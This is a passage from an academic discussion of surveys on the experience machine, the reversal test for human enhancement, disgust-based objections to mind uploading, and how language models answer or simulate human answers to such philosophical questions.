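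| Boris, equal enjoyment | Half and half | Neither | 10% |

A preference for reality persists when the thought experiment is redesigned. In the last row, neither option offers more pleasure or better preserves an existing life, and nearly everyone chose reality. Status-quo bias can't explain that result, and neither can fear of malfunction, which the story explicitly ruled out. Many people, however, would give up reality for enough enjoyment. The share choosing the machine for Boris was 45 percentage points higher when it offered much more enjoyment, although the two samples differed and Rowland had changed other details.

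The evidence also still supports a preference for one's present life, most clearly in the Monaco version, where half the students turned down a real life of wealth. Neither a desire for reality nor a desire for pleasure explains that choice. Attachment to familiar people explains it at least as well as an irrational dislike of change does, and the 2018 survey makes that attachment more likely to be important. Whether the attachment is a bias depends partly on whether a person would still endorse it on reflection, which these surveys did not test.

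The second premise of Nozick's argument is therefore less secure than philosophers once assumed. The first three rows describe much the same offer, but the share who accepted it ranged from 16% to 42%. Even if most people refuse, they may do so as much out of love for their families as out of concern for reality. Rowland's result supports a more modest premise, that most people think a real life is better than an equally pleasant illusion. If they are right, hedonism is false, because it implies that the two lives are equally good.

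A learner couldn't predict what someone would choose from this modest premise alone. Maya may prefer reality when nothing else is at stake, but still enter the machine if it is pleasant enough or if her family is already inside. Those answers are consistent, and each could be a definite judgment about a different trade. But if she would stay in whichever life she already had, as loss aversion predicts, a researcher couldn't tell from her choices how much pleasure she thinks reality is worth. The researcher would have to separately vary how pleasant the machine is, which life she starts in and whether her family is inside, and ask her about each combination more than once.

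## Human enhancement and the preference for things as they are

Some people who refuse the experience machine may mainly want to keep the life they have, and people who reject enhancement may likewise be attached to current human abilities. De Brigard tested for this attachment by changing which life his students imagined starting in. For enhancement, philosophers have instead asked people who oppose raising an ability whether they would like to lower it.

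### Treatment, enhancement and the edge of normal

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* defines biomedical enhancement as improving capacities beyond normal, as opposed to restoring capacities that a disease has impaired. Suppose that doctors consider scores from 70 to 130 on a memory test normal, and that a safe drug adds ten points. Nora scores 72, Felix scores 128, and both are healthy. The drug raises Felix's score to 138, which is enhancement because it is above the normal range. It raises Nora's to 82, which is still within the normal range and restores nothing she had lost, so on this definition she has received neither treatment nor enhancement. On a broader definition, which counts any improvement to a healthy person, both have been enhanced. But if Nora had scored three points lower, her doctor might have diagnosed an impairment and prescribed the same drug as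 treatment.

Doctors could go by the cause of a low score instead of its level. Grace scored 128 before a head injury and now scores 98. Giving her the drug would then count as treatment because it restores part of what she lost, although her memory is already far better than Nora's. The normal range also depends on the population's scores. If everyone except Nora took the drug, the average would rise to 110 and the normal range would start at 80. Nora would then count as impaired even though her memory hadn't changed.

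The line doesn't match who would benefit most either. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argues that enhancing intelligence would do most for people in the lower half of the range, whose mistakes make their lives worse. If memory works the same way, Nora would gain more than Felix. The line is more useful for judging risk. A research consultant quoted in *Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function* points out that acceptable risks are harder to determine when the participant is already normal. Even so, a small risk might be worth taking for Nora but not for Felix, though both are normal.

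Most people also accept many ways of raising healthy people's capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) mentions exercise, music lessons and meditation. Opponents of a memory drug rarely object to better memories as such, so they need an objection to the drug itself or to its effects on society. In a survey, their answers may also depend on whether "a healthy person" makes them think of Nora or Felix.

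### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, consider a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. They set aside moral rules against particular methods and ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good. Critics have predicted that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. The test for whether such judgments come from status-quo bias has four steps:

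1. Someone judges that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering the trait would have good consequences.
3. If she says no, she is committed to thinking that small changes in either direction would make things worse, so the present level is better than those just above and below it.
4. She then has to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

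The third and fourth steps are easiest to understand on a graph, with the level of the trait on the horizontal axis and the goodness of the consequences on the vertical axis. Small changes in both directions make the consequences worse only at a peak of the curve. Most points are on a slope, where a change in one direction improves the consequences, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if average human intelligence were at a peak.

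Bostrom and Ord apply the test to *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not favour shortening lives to offset recent gains. It also denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. If its members think that both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, they need to argue for the present one. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose in a child, and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence.

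The appeal to coincidence depends on how the trait reached its present level. A room's comfortable temperature is no coincidence if the room has a thermostat. An objector can therefore meet the challenge by naming a process that pushes the trait toward its best level. The objector can also meet it by showing that the change itself would be costly or dangerous.

### Evolution, society and risk

Evolution is the obvious candidate for such a process. Bostrom and Ord accept that it has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies, but they doubt that it has optimized intelligence. Abstract reasoning matters more now than it did on the savanna. Large brains need a lot of energy and make birth harder, but they are less dangerous now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some useful combinations of genes may also never have evolved, and evolution favours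 reproduction over happiness. Sandberg agrees about brains but is more cautious about sleep. Lying unconscious among predators is very dangerous, yet all animals sleep, which suggests that sleep does something important that a drug to replace it might not do.

The present level of a trait can also be best because society has adapted to it. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord concede that people may reasonably prefer to keep average height as it is. But they expect higher intelligence to bring permanent benefits after a temporary disruption, such as rewriting school curricula. Americans can believe the metric system is better than their own and still reasonably decline to pay for the switch. Similarly, someone can object to the transition to higher intelligence without thinking that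 present intelligence is ideal.

Enhancement raises a different problem of fairness if only the rich can afford it. Suppose a small rise in their intelligence brings benefits worth c but does harm worth e by increasing inequality. If a small fall has exactly the opposite effects, the rise has a net value of c − e and the fall e − c, which can't both be negative. Someone who opposes the rise on grounds of equality should therefore welcome slight brain damage among the rich, unless she can explain why the effects of a fall don't mirror those of a rise.

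The result is different for someone of average welfare in an otherwise equal society, because any change makes her unequal to the others. The rise is worth c − e and the fall is worth −c − e, so both are negative if equality matters enough. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge this limitation in a footnote. The test is better at exposing weak arguments about enhancing the rich than at settling what equality requires for everyone else.

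Risk can justify leaving things as they are even when the present level isn't best. A change with a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 200 has an expected value of 9 − 20, or −11. Bostrom and Ord reply that nobody knows the odds and that unforeseen effects may be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, music or literature. The example shows that unforeseen gains can be enormous, but not that they are more likely than unforeseen losses, and the people judging the outcome are those who benefited from it. Their stronger point is that greater intelligence might help people prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, so refusing it is risky too.

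A final reply is that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change enormously as they grow up and nobody regrets it on their behalf. The experiments by Schwenkler and colleagues suggest that ordinary people would not worry about becoming a numerically different person, since over 90% of participants counted only one person even after a drastic moral change. But an adult could accept that she would survive and still object to losing her present character. The comparison with children doesn't fully answer that objection, because adults have settled projects and attachments that most small children lack.

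### Poison in the water supply

Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to take all these replies into account at once. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. With illustrative scores, the story goes like this:

| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average score |
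|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison without therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poison with therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Poison gone | 0 | +5 | 105 |

Almost everyone would use the therapy to prevent the fall to 95. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 unless people intervene. Adding more of the poison to the water to keep the average at 100 seems absurd. But a society that lets the average rise to 105 ends up where it would have been if it had used the therapy on healthy people in the first place, so if the outcome is good in one case, it should be good in the other.

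The test separates two meanings of "status quo": the present level of intelligence, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. In ordinary debates about enhancement, preserving either means leaving people as they are. When the poison is about to vanish, keeping intelligence at its present level requires an intervention, so someone who wants to keep it there has to argue for brain damage. Someone who rejects the brain damage has already weighed the drawbacks and risks of living with an IQ of 105.

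This argument has gaps, however. People may refuse to add the poison because they think poisoning anyone is wrong, whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral differences, but a survey participant who says "don't poison the water" may not separate them from her judgment about the outcome. A preference for leaving things alone could also bias her towards letting the average rise. Researchers could reduce both problems by replacing the poison with a harmless vitamin that people would have to stop taking for the average to rise.

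The two routes also differ in what people know. By the time the poison disappears, they have had years to discover any medical side effects of the therapy. A society deciding whether to enhance healthy people has no such record. The therapy is safe by stipulation, but real opponents may not believe it. Neither society has lived with an average IQ of 105, so the double reversal test deals better with fears about the social effects of intelligence than with fears about the therapy itself.

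The argument's psychological claim also needs evidence. Bostrom and Ord expect that most people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it, but they report no survey of this. They rely on experiments from other areas, such as one in which two groups of California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group that already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. The two groups favored their existing service to almost the same degree, but nobody assigned the customers to their service at random, and they may have adapted their homes and habits to it.

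### Traits people don't want to change

In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than drugs for less fundamental traits, such as concentration. This suggests that people don't resist enhancement only because it is a change, since they might then be expected to resist improvements to every trait about equally.

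According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants who rated 19 traits considered reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most. Sandberg, apparently describing the same research, says that only 9% of students were willing to enhance their kindness.

Kindness may be a special case, though. Reynolds (2020) describes research by Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin in which people gave moral traits such as honesty and compassion a low priority for self-improvement, even with no drug involved. *What's In It for Me?*, a set of preregistered studies with British participants, attributes this low priority to beliefs about how much moral improvement would reduce a person's own well-being. A kinder person may give away more money or find it harder to refuse requests. So some of the 91% who didn't want the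 drug may have thought that being kinder would not benefit them. This explanation is less plausible for the reluctance about social comfort, because social comfort mostly benefits the person who has it.

The reluctance probably isn't a fear of ceasing to exist either. Tobia's participants were less inclined to say a man had become a different person when he went from cruel to kind than when he went from kind to cruel. If that fear explained the reluctance, kindness should seem like one of the safer traits to increase.

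More people were also interested in a drug when its advertising tagline said it would enable their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, and the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. This is a framing effect if the two taglines describe the same pill with the same results, but people may have understood them as different claims. A shy woman who thinks she is sociable underneath may welcome a pill that lets her show it, but refuse one that would give her a personality she doesn't recognise. Her wish to remain herself could then be stable even though her answer about the pill changes with the tagline. An advertiser has no evidence about which description is true of her, so a survey that used only one tagline would misrepresent how willing she is to take the drug.

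### Using a drug and allowing others to use it

Riis and colleagues also found that people who considered an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legalised, but no more willing to take it. According to Mind Hacks, people mostly cited authenticity as their reason for refusing a drug, and fairness in competition as their reason for banning one. "Would you take it?" and "Should it be legal?" are therefore poor substitutes for each other. A student might support a ban on concentration pills because they give other students an advantage, but take them if they were legal to avoid falling behind.

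Public surveys cover different technologies and different decisions. The first two rows below come from the literature review by Thornton and colleagues, the third from Drug Discovery and Development's *Swiss Students' View of Brain-Doping* (2015), and the last from participants who used the "Afterlives" website.

| Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 visitors to a robotics exhibition (published 2005) | Having their mobile phone implanted in their brain | Mostly negative |
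| Representative sample of Americans (Pew Research Center, 2016) | Chips in healthy people's brains to improve concentration and information processing | About two-thirds worried and would not want one |
| About 3,000 students in Switzerland (2015) | Drugs for cognitive enhancement | 70% called them unfair |
| 128 people recruited online (2023–2024) | Using science and technology to develop physically and mentally | All but a small minority in favour |

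The first three results are about a decade old or older, so they can't show what the public thinks of brain implants or cognitive drugs in 2026. The contrast with the last row is still informative. People can agree that technology should help people develop without committing to an operation, and the same 128 people were less keen when the development meant a robot body. Their enthusiasm may also partly reflect the kind of person who volunteers for a study of mind uploading. Sattler and Pietralla (2022), whose study Thornton and colleagues also describe, made a more direct comparison and found that people were more likely to accept neurotechnology that restores normal function than neurotechnology that produces superior function.

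None of these questions concerned embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos partly by their genes. Answers about pills or implants are a poor guide to opinion on embryo selection. Selecting an embryo doesn't alter anyone's character, so a wish to remain oneself can't explain opposition to it. Opponents may instead worry about inequality, the rejected embryos, or the degree of control that Sandel dislikes.

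### What the reluctance consists of

Safety is part of the explanation, but some people object even when they imagine that the risks are low. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* reports interviews with researchers who work on electrodes that stimulate the brain in response to its activity. Of these researchers, 43% had other ethical reservations about using the electrodes for enhancement, even if the risks were minimised. One had no objection to treatment but disliked the idea of using them to become "a better athlete or a better student". Another was more comfortable with cognitive enhancement than with "changing who someone is", much like the young people Riis and colleagues questioned. These researchers know the technology well, so ignorance of it is unlikely to explain their reservations.

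The wish to remain oneself is the best-supported explanation for why people refuse drugs that affect emotion and personality, because it accounts for both the differences between traits and the effect of the taglines. It can also pass the reversal test. A woman who doesn't want to become either more or less sociable may value her present level because it is hers, without believing that it is ideal for people in general. Bostrom and Ord count only errors about which outcome is better as status quo bias, not preferences of this kind. Her preference would not, however, justify the belief that society would be worse off if everybody were more sociable.

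Fairness explains more of the opposition to cognitive drugs, because people consider the abilities these drugs improve less fundamental to who they are but more useful in competition. Some of this opposition should disappear if the benefit doesn't depend on being ahead of others. Sandberg contrasts height, which helps tall men get ahead only while others are shorter, with intelligence, which can benefit everybody because clever people solve problems and cooperate. An objector who cares only about competition should accept a drug that is free to all and improves medical research, but may still reject one that only helps students outrank each other.

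Status-quo bias is harder to find in these results. It could explain why one of the brain-stimulation researchers used the word "unnatural", and Bostrom and Ord speculate that it partly explains why people prefer what is natural. But none of the surveys asked the same people about raising a trait, lowering it and keeping a rise that had already happened. Someone who rejected both changes but would keep an accidental rise of five points would show the pattern that the double reversal test predicts. To count this as bias, researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the person trusted the accidental rise only because nothing had gone wrong with it so far.

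## Disgust and the rejection of uploading and enhancement

Someone who calls a brain implant "unnatural" may be expressing disgust as well as a preference for things as they are. Some philosophers would treat her disgust as evidence that the implant is wrong, while others would treat it as a reason to discount her judgment. A learner likewise has to decide whether her answer comes from one of her values or only from a reflex.

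### Kass's defence of repugnance

The American bioethicist Leon Kass, who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, defended such reactions in a 1997 magazine article about human cloning, written after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. The expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), admits that "Revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But Kass thinks that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples include incest between a father and a consenting daughter, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He doubts that anyone can give a fully adequate argument against these acts, and thinks that explaining why incest is wrong by the genetic risks of inbreeding misses how terrible it is. If the lack of a complete argument doesn't discredit people's horror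 at incest, it doesn't by itself discredit their horror at cloning.

The argument is most persuasive when it treats repugnance as evidence rather than proof. A native English speaker can hear that "the red big house" is wrong without being able to state the rule for ordering adjectives, and her ear is good evidence that there is a rule. Kass similarly takes widespread revulsion as initial evidence of a violation, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition. He also tries to state part of what the revulsion is about, arguing that cloning would confuse the identity of a child who is a parent's twin, turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and give parents despotic control over who their child will be.

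Kass's concern extends beyond cloning to biotechnological powers that, he warns in *Preventing a Brave New World*, threaten to produce a "post-human" future. But his reasons don't apply equally to every technology. The objections about manufacture and control don't apply to an adult who uploads herself or takes a memory pill, because she isn't designing anyone else. They are more relevant to embryo selection. The worry about identity is relevant to uploading, at least if there could be several copies of the same person.

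### The debunking argument

Critics of Kass call this kind of reaction the "yuck factor". According to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*, they complain that public policy should be rational and should not follow responses that evolved to protect people from dangers such as spiders. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Disgust causes people to judge that uploading or enhancement is wrong.
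2. Disgust does not respond to the features that would make uploading or enhancement wrong.
3. The judgment therefore loses the support it seemed to have from people's intuitions.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that uploading is permissible. They would show only that disgust at uploading isn't evidence against it. Someone who also opposes uploading because an emulation might suffer would still have that reason.

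### Who condemns uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 participants to look for traits that predict condemnation. Participants read the story of the scientist who injects himself with tiny machines and wakes up inside a computer, then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". Questionnaires measured how much moral importance they gave to purity and decency, how familiar they were with science fiction and, in the last two studies, how easily sexual matters disgusted them. One item on the disgust scale was hearing two strangers have sex.

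The table shows how much approval changed with each extra point on a questionnaire, with the other predictors held constant. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Purity norms | Sexual disgust | Science fiction | Variation explained by all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Americans online | 268 | −0.25 | – | +0.10 | 20% |
| Study 1, visitors to a Finnish library | 160 | −0.27 | – | +0.24 | 31% |
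| Study 2, same library | 221 | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32% |
| Study 3, Finnish students online | 303 | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9% |

These associations are consistent but modest. In Study 2, two people who differed by three points in sexual disgust would differ by about 0.6 points in approval. Sensitivity to pathogen disgust, such as revulsion at stepping in dog mess, did not predict condemnation. The purity results are weaker evidence about disgust than they may appear, because people completing the purity scale give moral opinions, such as whether chastity is a virtue. Their scores may reflect a moral outlook that includes disapproval of uploading, whether or not they feel disgusted.

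Changing the story made no detectable difference. In Study 1, the scientist uploaded his mind to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In Study 2, he swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them, and the researchers varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described his feelings afterwards. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind goes. But with only about 40 readers per version, Study 1 had about a 40% chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions.

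Participants also rated how disgusting or "dirty" they found the scientist's actions. The averages ranged from 2.7 to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most people probably felt little disgust. This weakens any attempt to extend Kass's argument to uploading, because the argument shifts the burden of proof only if the revulsion is widespread.

The 2018 paper also reports that people who feared death or condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and interprets this as a sign that they saw it as a way to extend life. The result for suicide is doubtful, because all four items on the scale express acceptance of suicide, such as that people should have the right to take their own lives, and the method section says that high scores mean approval. If that is right, people who accepted suicide were more favourable to uploading, which suggests the opposite interpretation. The association with attitudes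 to suicide also disappeared when the researchers controlled for moral outlook, and the association with fear of death was no longer significant once they added disgust.

### Approval and manipulative personalities

Three years later, the group tested a worry among AI safety researchers that uploading might appeal to callous people who would misuse it. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) presented the story to 1,007 native English speakers. People more prone to sexual disgust approved less of uploading (a correlation of −0.32), but pathogen disgust was only weakly related to approval (−0.08). The participants may be the same 1,007 people as in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, which found less approval among believers in an afterlife.

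The researchers predicted that psychopathy would be associated with approval, but they found only a weak link, which disappeared when they adjusted the statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a tendency toward manipulation and calculated self-interest, and found a more robust association. Machiavellianism had a simple correlation of 0.18 with approval, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation. Because this analysis was exploratory, it needs a replication in which researchers predict the result in advance.

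The finding also shows a danger in discounting people's judgments because of the psychological traits associated with them. If the link with sexual disgust were a reason to discount condemnation of uploading, the link with Machiavellianism ought to be a reason to discount approval of it. Neither correlation shows why any particular person holds their view.

### What familiarity does

Kass says that cloning repels people because it violates things they rightly value, not because it is strange or new. The results on science fiction are some evidence against the equivalent claim about uploading, since people familiar with such stories were less inclined to condemn it. Koverola and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people more exposed to science fiction were readier to accept brain implants that enhance cognition. If strangeness causes part of the opposition to a technology, that part should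 fade as people get used to the idea.

Kass, however, thinks films, cartoons and jokes have "softened up" the public to cloning. On his view, familiarity makes people less sensitive to a real wrong, much as a surgeon who gets used to blood may also stop noticing a patient's fear. The correlations don't show which explanation is right. They may not even show that familiarity changes anyone's mind, because people who already like the idea of uploading may be more likely to seek out science fiction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read such stories for several months, but they would still have to judge whether any increase in approval was an improvement.

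### Does disgust cause the judgment?

The first premise of the debunking argument is causal, but the studies of uploading are correlational. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three ways disgust and moral judgment might be connected. Judging an act wrong may produce disgust. Disgust may make an existing judgment harsher. Or disgust may by itself lead people to condemn an act they would otherwise consider neutral. The debunking argument works only if the second or third is true.

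Kass's argument also works only if the disgust comes before the moral judgment. If people feel disgusted by uploading only because they already think it is wrong, their disgust gives them no further evidence that it is wrong.

To test whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, experimenters have exposed people to something unpleasant, such as a foul smell, and then asked them to judge unrelated wrongdoing. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 such experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' bias towards positive results. They add that even 0.11 is an upper limit because of flaws common to these experiments.

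The most striking result has not held up well either. In a 2011 experiment with only 57 participants, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found that people who had drunk a bitter herbal liquid judged moral offences more harshly than people who had drunk water, by over one standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants, who judged acts such as eating one's dead dog or taking bribes (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The pooled effects were much smaller than in the original, and all were compatible with zero. In one analysis, the bitter drink did lead to harsher judgments than water, but not harsher than fruit punch. If disgust were responsible, it should have led to harsher judgments than both.

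These experiments count against the idea that any unrelated disgust affects moral judgment. They are less informative about disgust at the act being judged, which is the kind Kass defends. Someone who recoils from uploading is reacting to uploading itself, whereas a bitter drink has nothing to do with bribery. To test the effect of disgust at the act, researchers would have to make the procedure more or less revolting without changing its outcome, check that people's disgust had changed, and see whether their condemnation changed too. Replacing the needle with a capsule came close to such a test, but the disgust ratings hardly changed.

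Easily disgusted people tend to be stricter moral judges. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23. But strictness might cause the disgust. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter dog mess or body odour because someone has broken a social rule, so strict people may notice such things more and feel disgusted more often. Conservatism might also cause both disgust and strictness, although the link between sexual disgust and disapproval of uploading remained when Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for political orientation, which they measured with a single question.

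Another possibility is that some people react strongly to everything. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity predicts evaluations that have nothing to do with morality. But a general tendency to react strongly can't easily explain the results for uploading, because it should affect pathogen disgust as well. Judging by the 2021 correlations, sexual disgust predicts disapproval almost as well among people who are equally sensitive to pathogens as it does among people overall. Sexual disgust therefore seems to have a specific link to disapproval of uploading, but there is no good evidence yet that disgust causes the disapproval.

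### Does disgust track anything that matters?

Theories of how disgust evolved seem to support the second premise. On one theory that Landy and Goodwin describe, disgust originally helped people avoid disease and later also helped them avoid unsuitable sexual partners. An emulation carries no germs and nobody in the story considers it as a sexual partner, so disgust at uploading looks like a false alarm. But a response can acquire new uses. Landy and Goodwin also describe the view that disgust came to help groups punish people who break moral rules, although a rule isn't good just because disgust helps enforce it.

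In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that sexual disgust in particular might be relevant because nobody could have biological children with a person who had digitised their brain. According to the release, digital copies could also multiply by dividing, as amoebas do, which would make sex obsolete. Kass would see this as a serious loss. He argues that sex is linked to mortality, because an organism that divides preserves itself, while sexual beings die and leave children in their place.

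This suggestion does not fit the evidence very well. The story mentions neither sex nor reproduction, and only one emulation wakes up. It is also unclear why people who find sexual matters disgusting would most regret the end of sexual reproduction. The 2018 paper proposes instead that both reactions are responses to treating a person as an object, since some items on the sexual disgust scale describe being the target of unwanted fantasies. If so, disgust would be a response to something morally important, but nobody has tested this. Laakasuo says in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that his group has repeatedly found the link but still cannot explain it.

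Critics might instead argue that disgust has often been wrong on other questions. Landy and Goodwin cite research in which disgust-sensitive people were more opposed to gay marriage, and anyone who thinks that opposition is mistaken has a reason to distrust disgust. Kass would use incest and cannibalism as the test cases and conclude that disgust can be trusted. Neither side can judge how often disgust is right without first deciding which acts are wrong. The second premise is therefore partly a moral claim, and someone who shares Kass's view of sex and parenthood has no reason to accept it on psychological evidence alone.

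A more limited objection to relying on repugnance is that it lacks the support that makes a speaker's sense of grammar trustworthy. Other speakers notice the same grammatical mistakes, and linguists can usually find the rule. With uploading, most people report little disgust, and those who feel more of it differ from the rest in a trait with no known connection to whether uploading is objectionable. Their disgust may be a reason to look for an objection to uploading, but it is weak evidence that there is one.

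### Approving, using and surviving

Moral approval of uploading, willingness to upload, and belief that one would survive it are different attitudes. Ivan thinks adults should be free to upload themselves, but he would never do it because he thinks the emulation would be somebody else. Sofia thinks she would survive and would upload if she were dying, even though she finds the procedure degrading and thinks the scientist was wrong to develop it. On a questionnaire about the scientist's conduct, Ivan would express approval and Sofia disapproval, so a learner that used their answers to predict who would upload would be wrong about both.

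In Laakasuo and colleagues' studies, sexual disgust predicted only the first of these three answers. Their approval scales measure whether participants think the scientist acted rightly and whether the law should allow what the scientist did, so the link with Machiavellianism doesn't show that manipulative people want to upload themselves. Riis and colleagues found that people who considered an enhancement morally acceptable were no more willing to take it, which is a reason to expect the same gap for uploading. The studies also can't show whether disgust affects beliefs about survival, because participants read that the scientist wakes up.

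Laakasuo and colleagues also did not ask the same people twice. Even a participant who gave the same answer both times might change it once she understood the case better. Researchers could test this by telling an easily disgusted participant that sexual disgust predicts condemnation of uploading, explaining what psychologists do and don't know about the link, and asking her again whether the scientist did anything wrong.

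## How language models answer the same questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are real examples of the learner that earlier sections imagined. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it by people, and then train them further to act as helpful assistants, a stage called post-training. Most current models will answer if someone asks whether a traveller survives teletransportation. How much the answer reveals about human judgment depends on which of three tasks the question sets:

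| Task | Example | Can a survey of people show the answer to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a verdict | Does the traveller survive? | No |
| Predicting people | What percentage of philosophers think she survives? | Yes |
| Describing itself | If another computer ran an exact copy of you, would it be you? | No |

To measure how well a model has learned human judgment, it has to be asked to predict people's answers rather than give its own. A model could answer "death" and still correctly predict that about a third of philosophers favour survival, as a well-informed philosopher could.

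No published study seems to have tested whether current models can predict the percentage of people who give each answer to the vignettes about identity, uploading and the experience machine. The nearest evidence comes from models' own verdicts on these cases and from attempts to use models to predict human answers to other questions.

### Verdicts on the human cases

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 all declined the experience machine and favoured the psychological view of personal identity. On the teletransporter, GPT-4o answered "death" because the new body is a replica, while the other three answered "survival". These models are now several generations old, and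 one answer from each doesn't show whether the model would repeat it.

The website Opper publishes informal polls in which several models vote and explain their votes. In a poll about someone who uploads a clone of their consciousness, Claude Opus 4.6 read the other models' arguments and changed its vote to "No", meaning that the original person would no longer be alive. It said the decisive argument was that if the original and the upload could exist side by side, they must be two different individuals. Wiley and Koene have a reply to this argument, and the model might have voted differently if it had read their reply last. In another Opper poll, Kimi K2.6 voted against plugging into the experience machine because well-being also depends on really knowing people and really doing things.

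In the Qualia Garden polls, many models answer each survey question a few times. This is better than asking once, but a few repeats still leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that answers "death" ten times out of ten could still give another answer up to about 26% of the time, since a model with that rate would give ten "death" answers in a row about once in 20 series. Repeating a question also can't rule out that its wording affected the answers.

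The answers of 20 models are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) point out in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* that models share training data and methods. If they all learned from the same textbook treatment of the experience machine, their agreement is little more informative than one model's answer. Polls like these can suggest experiments, but they provide almost no evidence of how accurately a model could predict people.

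### Predicting people by impersonating them

The most detailed comparison of language models' and humans' answers to philosophical questions concerns scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it is. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right).

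GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, impersonated each of the 535 people in turn. For a physicist, the prompt stated the person's field, years of research, and whether the work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. For a philosopher, it gave the person's position in the debate, such as structural realism. The model then had to return 30 numbers.

On average across the 30 statements, the model's mean rating of a statement was 8.4 points away from the human mean for physicists and 8.9 points away for philosophers. For physicists, the difference was 0.3 points on whether electrons exist but 24.6 on whether general relativity is merely a useful tool. The model also reproduced the finding that physicists lean more towards realism than philosophers do, but with a gap of 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

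The result for physicists is more impressive because the prompts contained nothing about their philosophical views. A prompt that includes a philosopher's position already contains much of the answer. A teletransportation experiment would have the same problem if its prompts included a respondent's belief that a person is a living organism.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the model's answers were more coherent than people's, meaning that it was less likely to endorse both realism and its opposite. Such coherence would be a fault in a model of people's judgments about survival. Many of the people Nichols and Bruno surveyed apparently thought that survival requires memories but still expected to feel pain after losing theirs, and a more coherent model would misrepresent them.

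### Why a matching average is not enough

If half the participants rate a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, a model that answers 50 every time matches their average but is 40 points away from every participant's rating.

Something similar happened in the realism study. The model's ratings formed a bell curve around a central value. Human ratings were spread almost evenly across the scale for some statements and piled up toward one end for most others. The standard deviation was on average 14.7 points larger among real physicists than among simulated ones, and 12.2 points larger among philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the populations resemble each other on average, but acknowledge that the similarity between individuals and their simulated counterparts can be limited.

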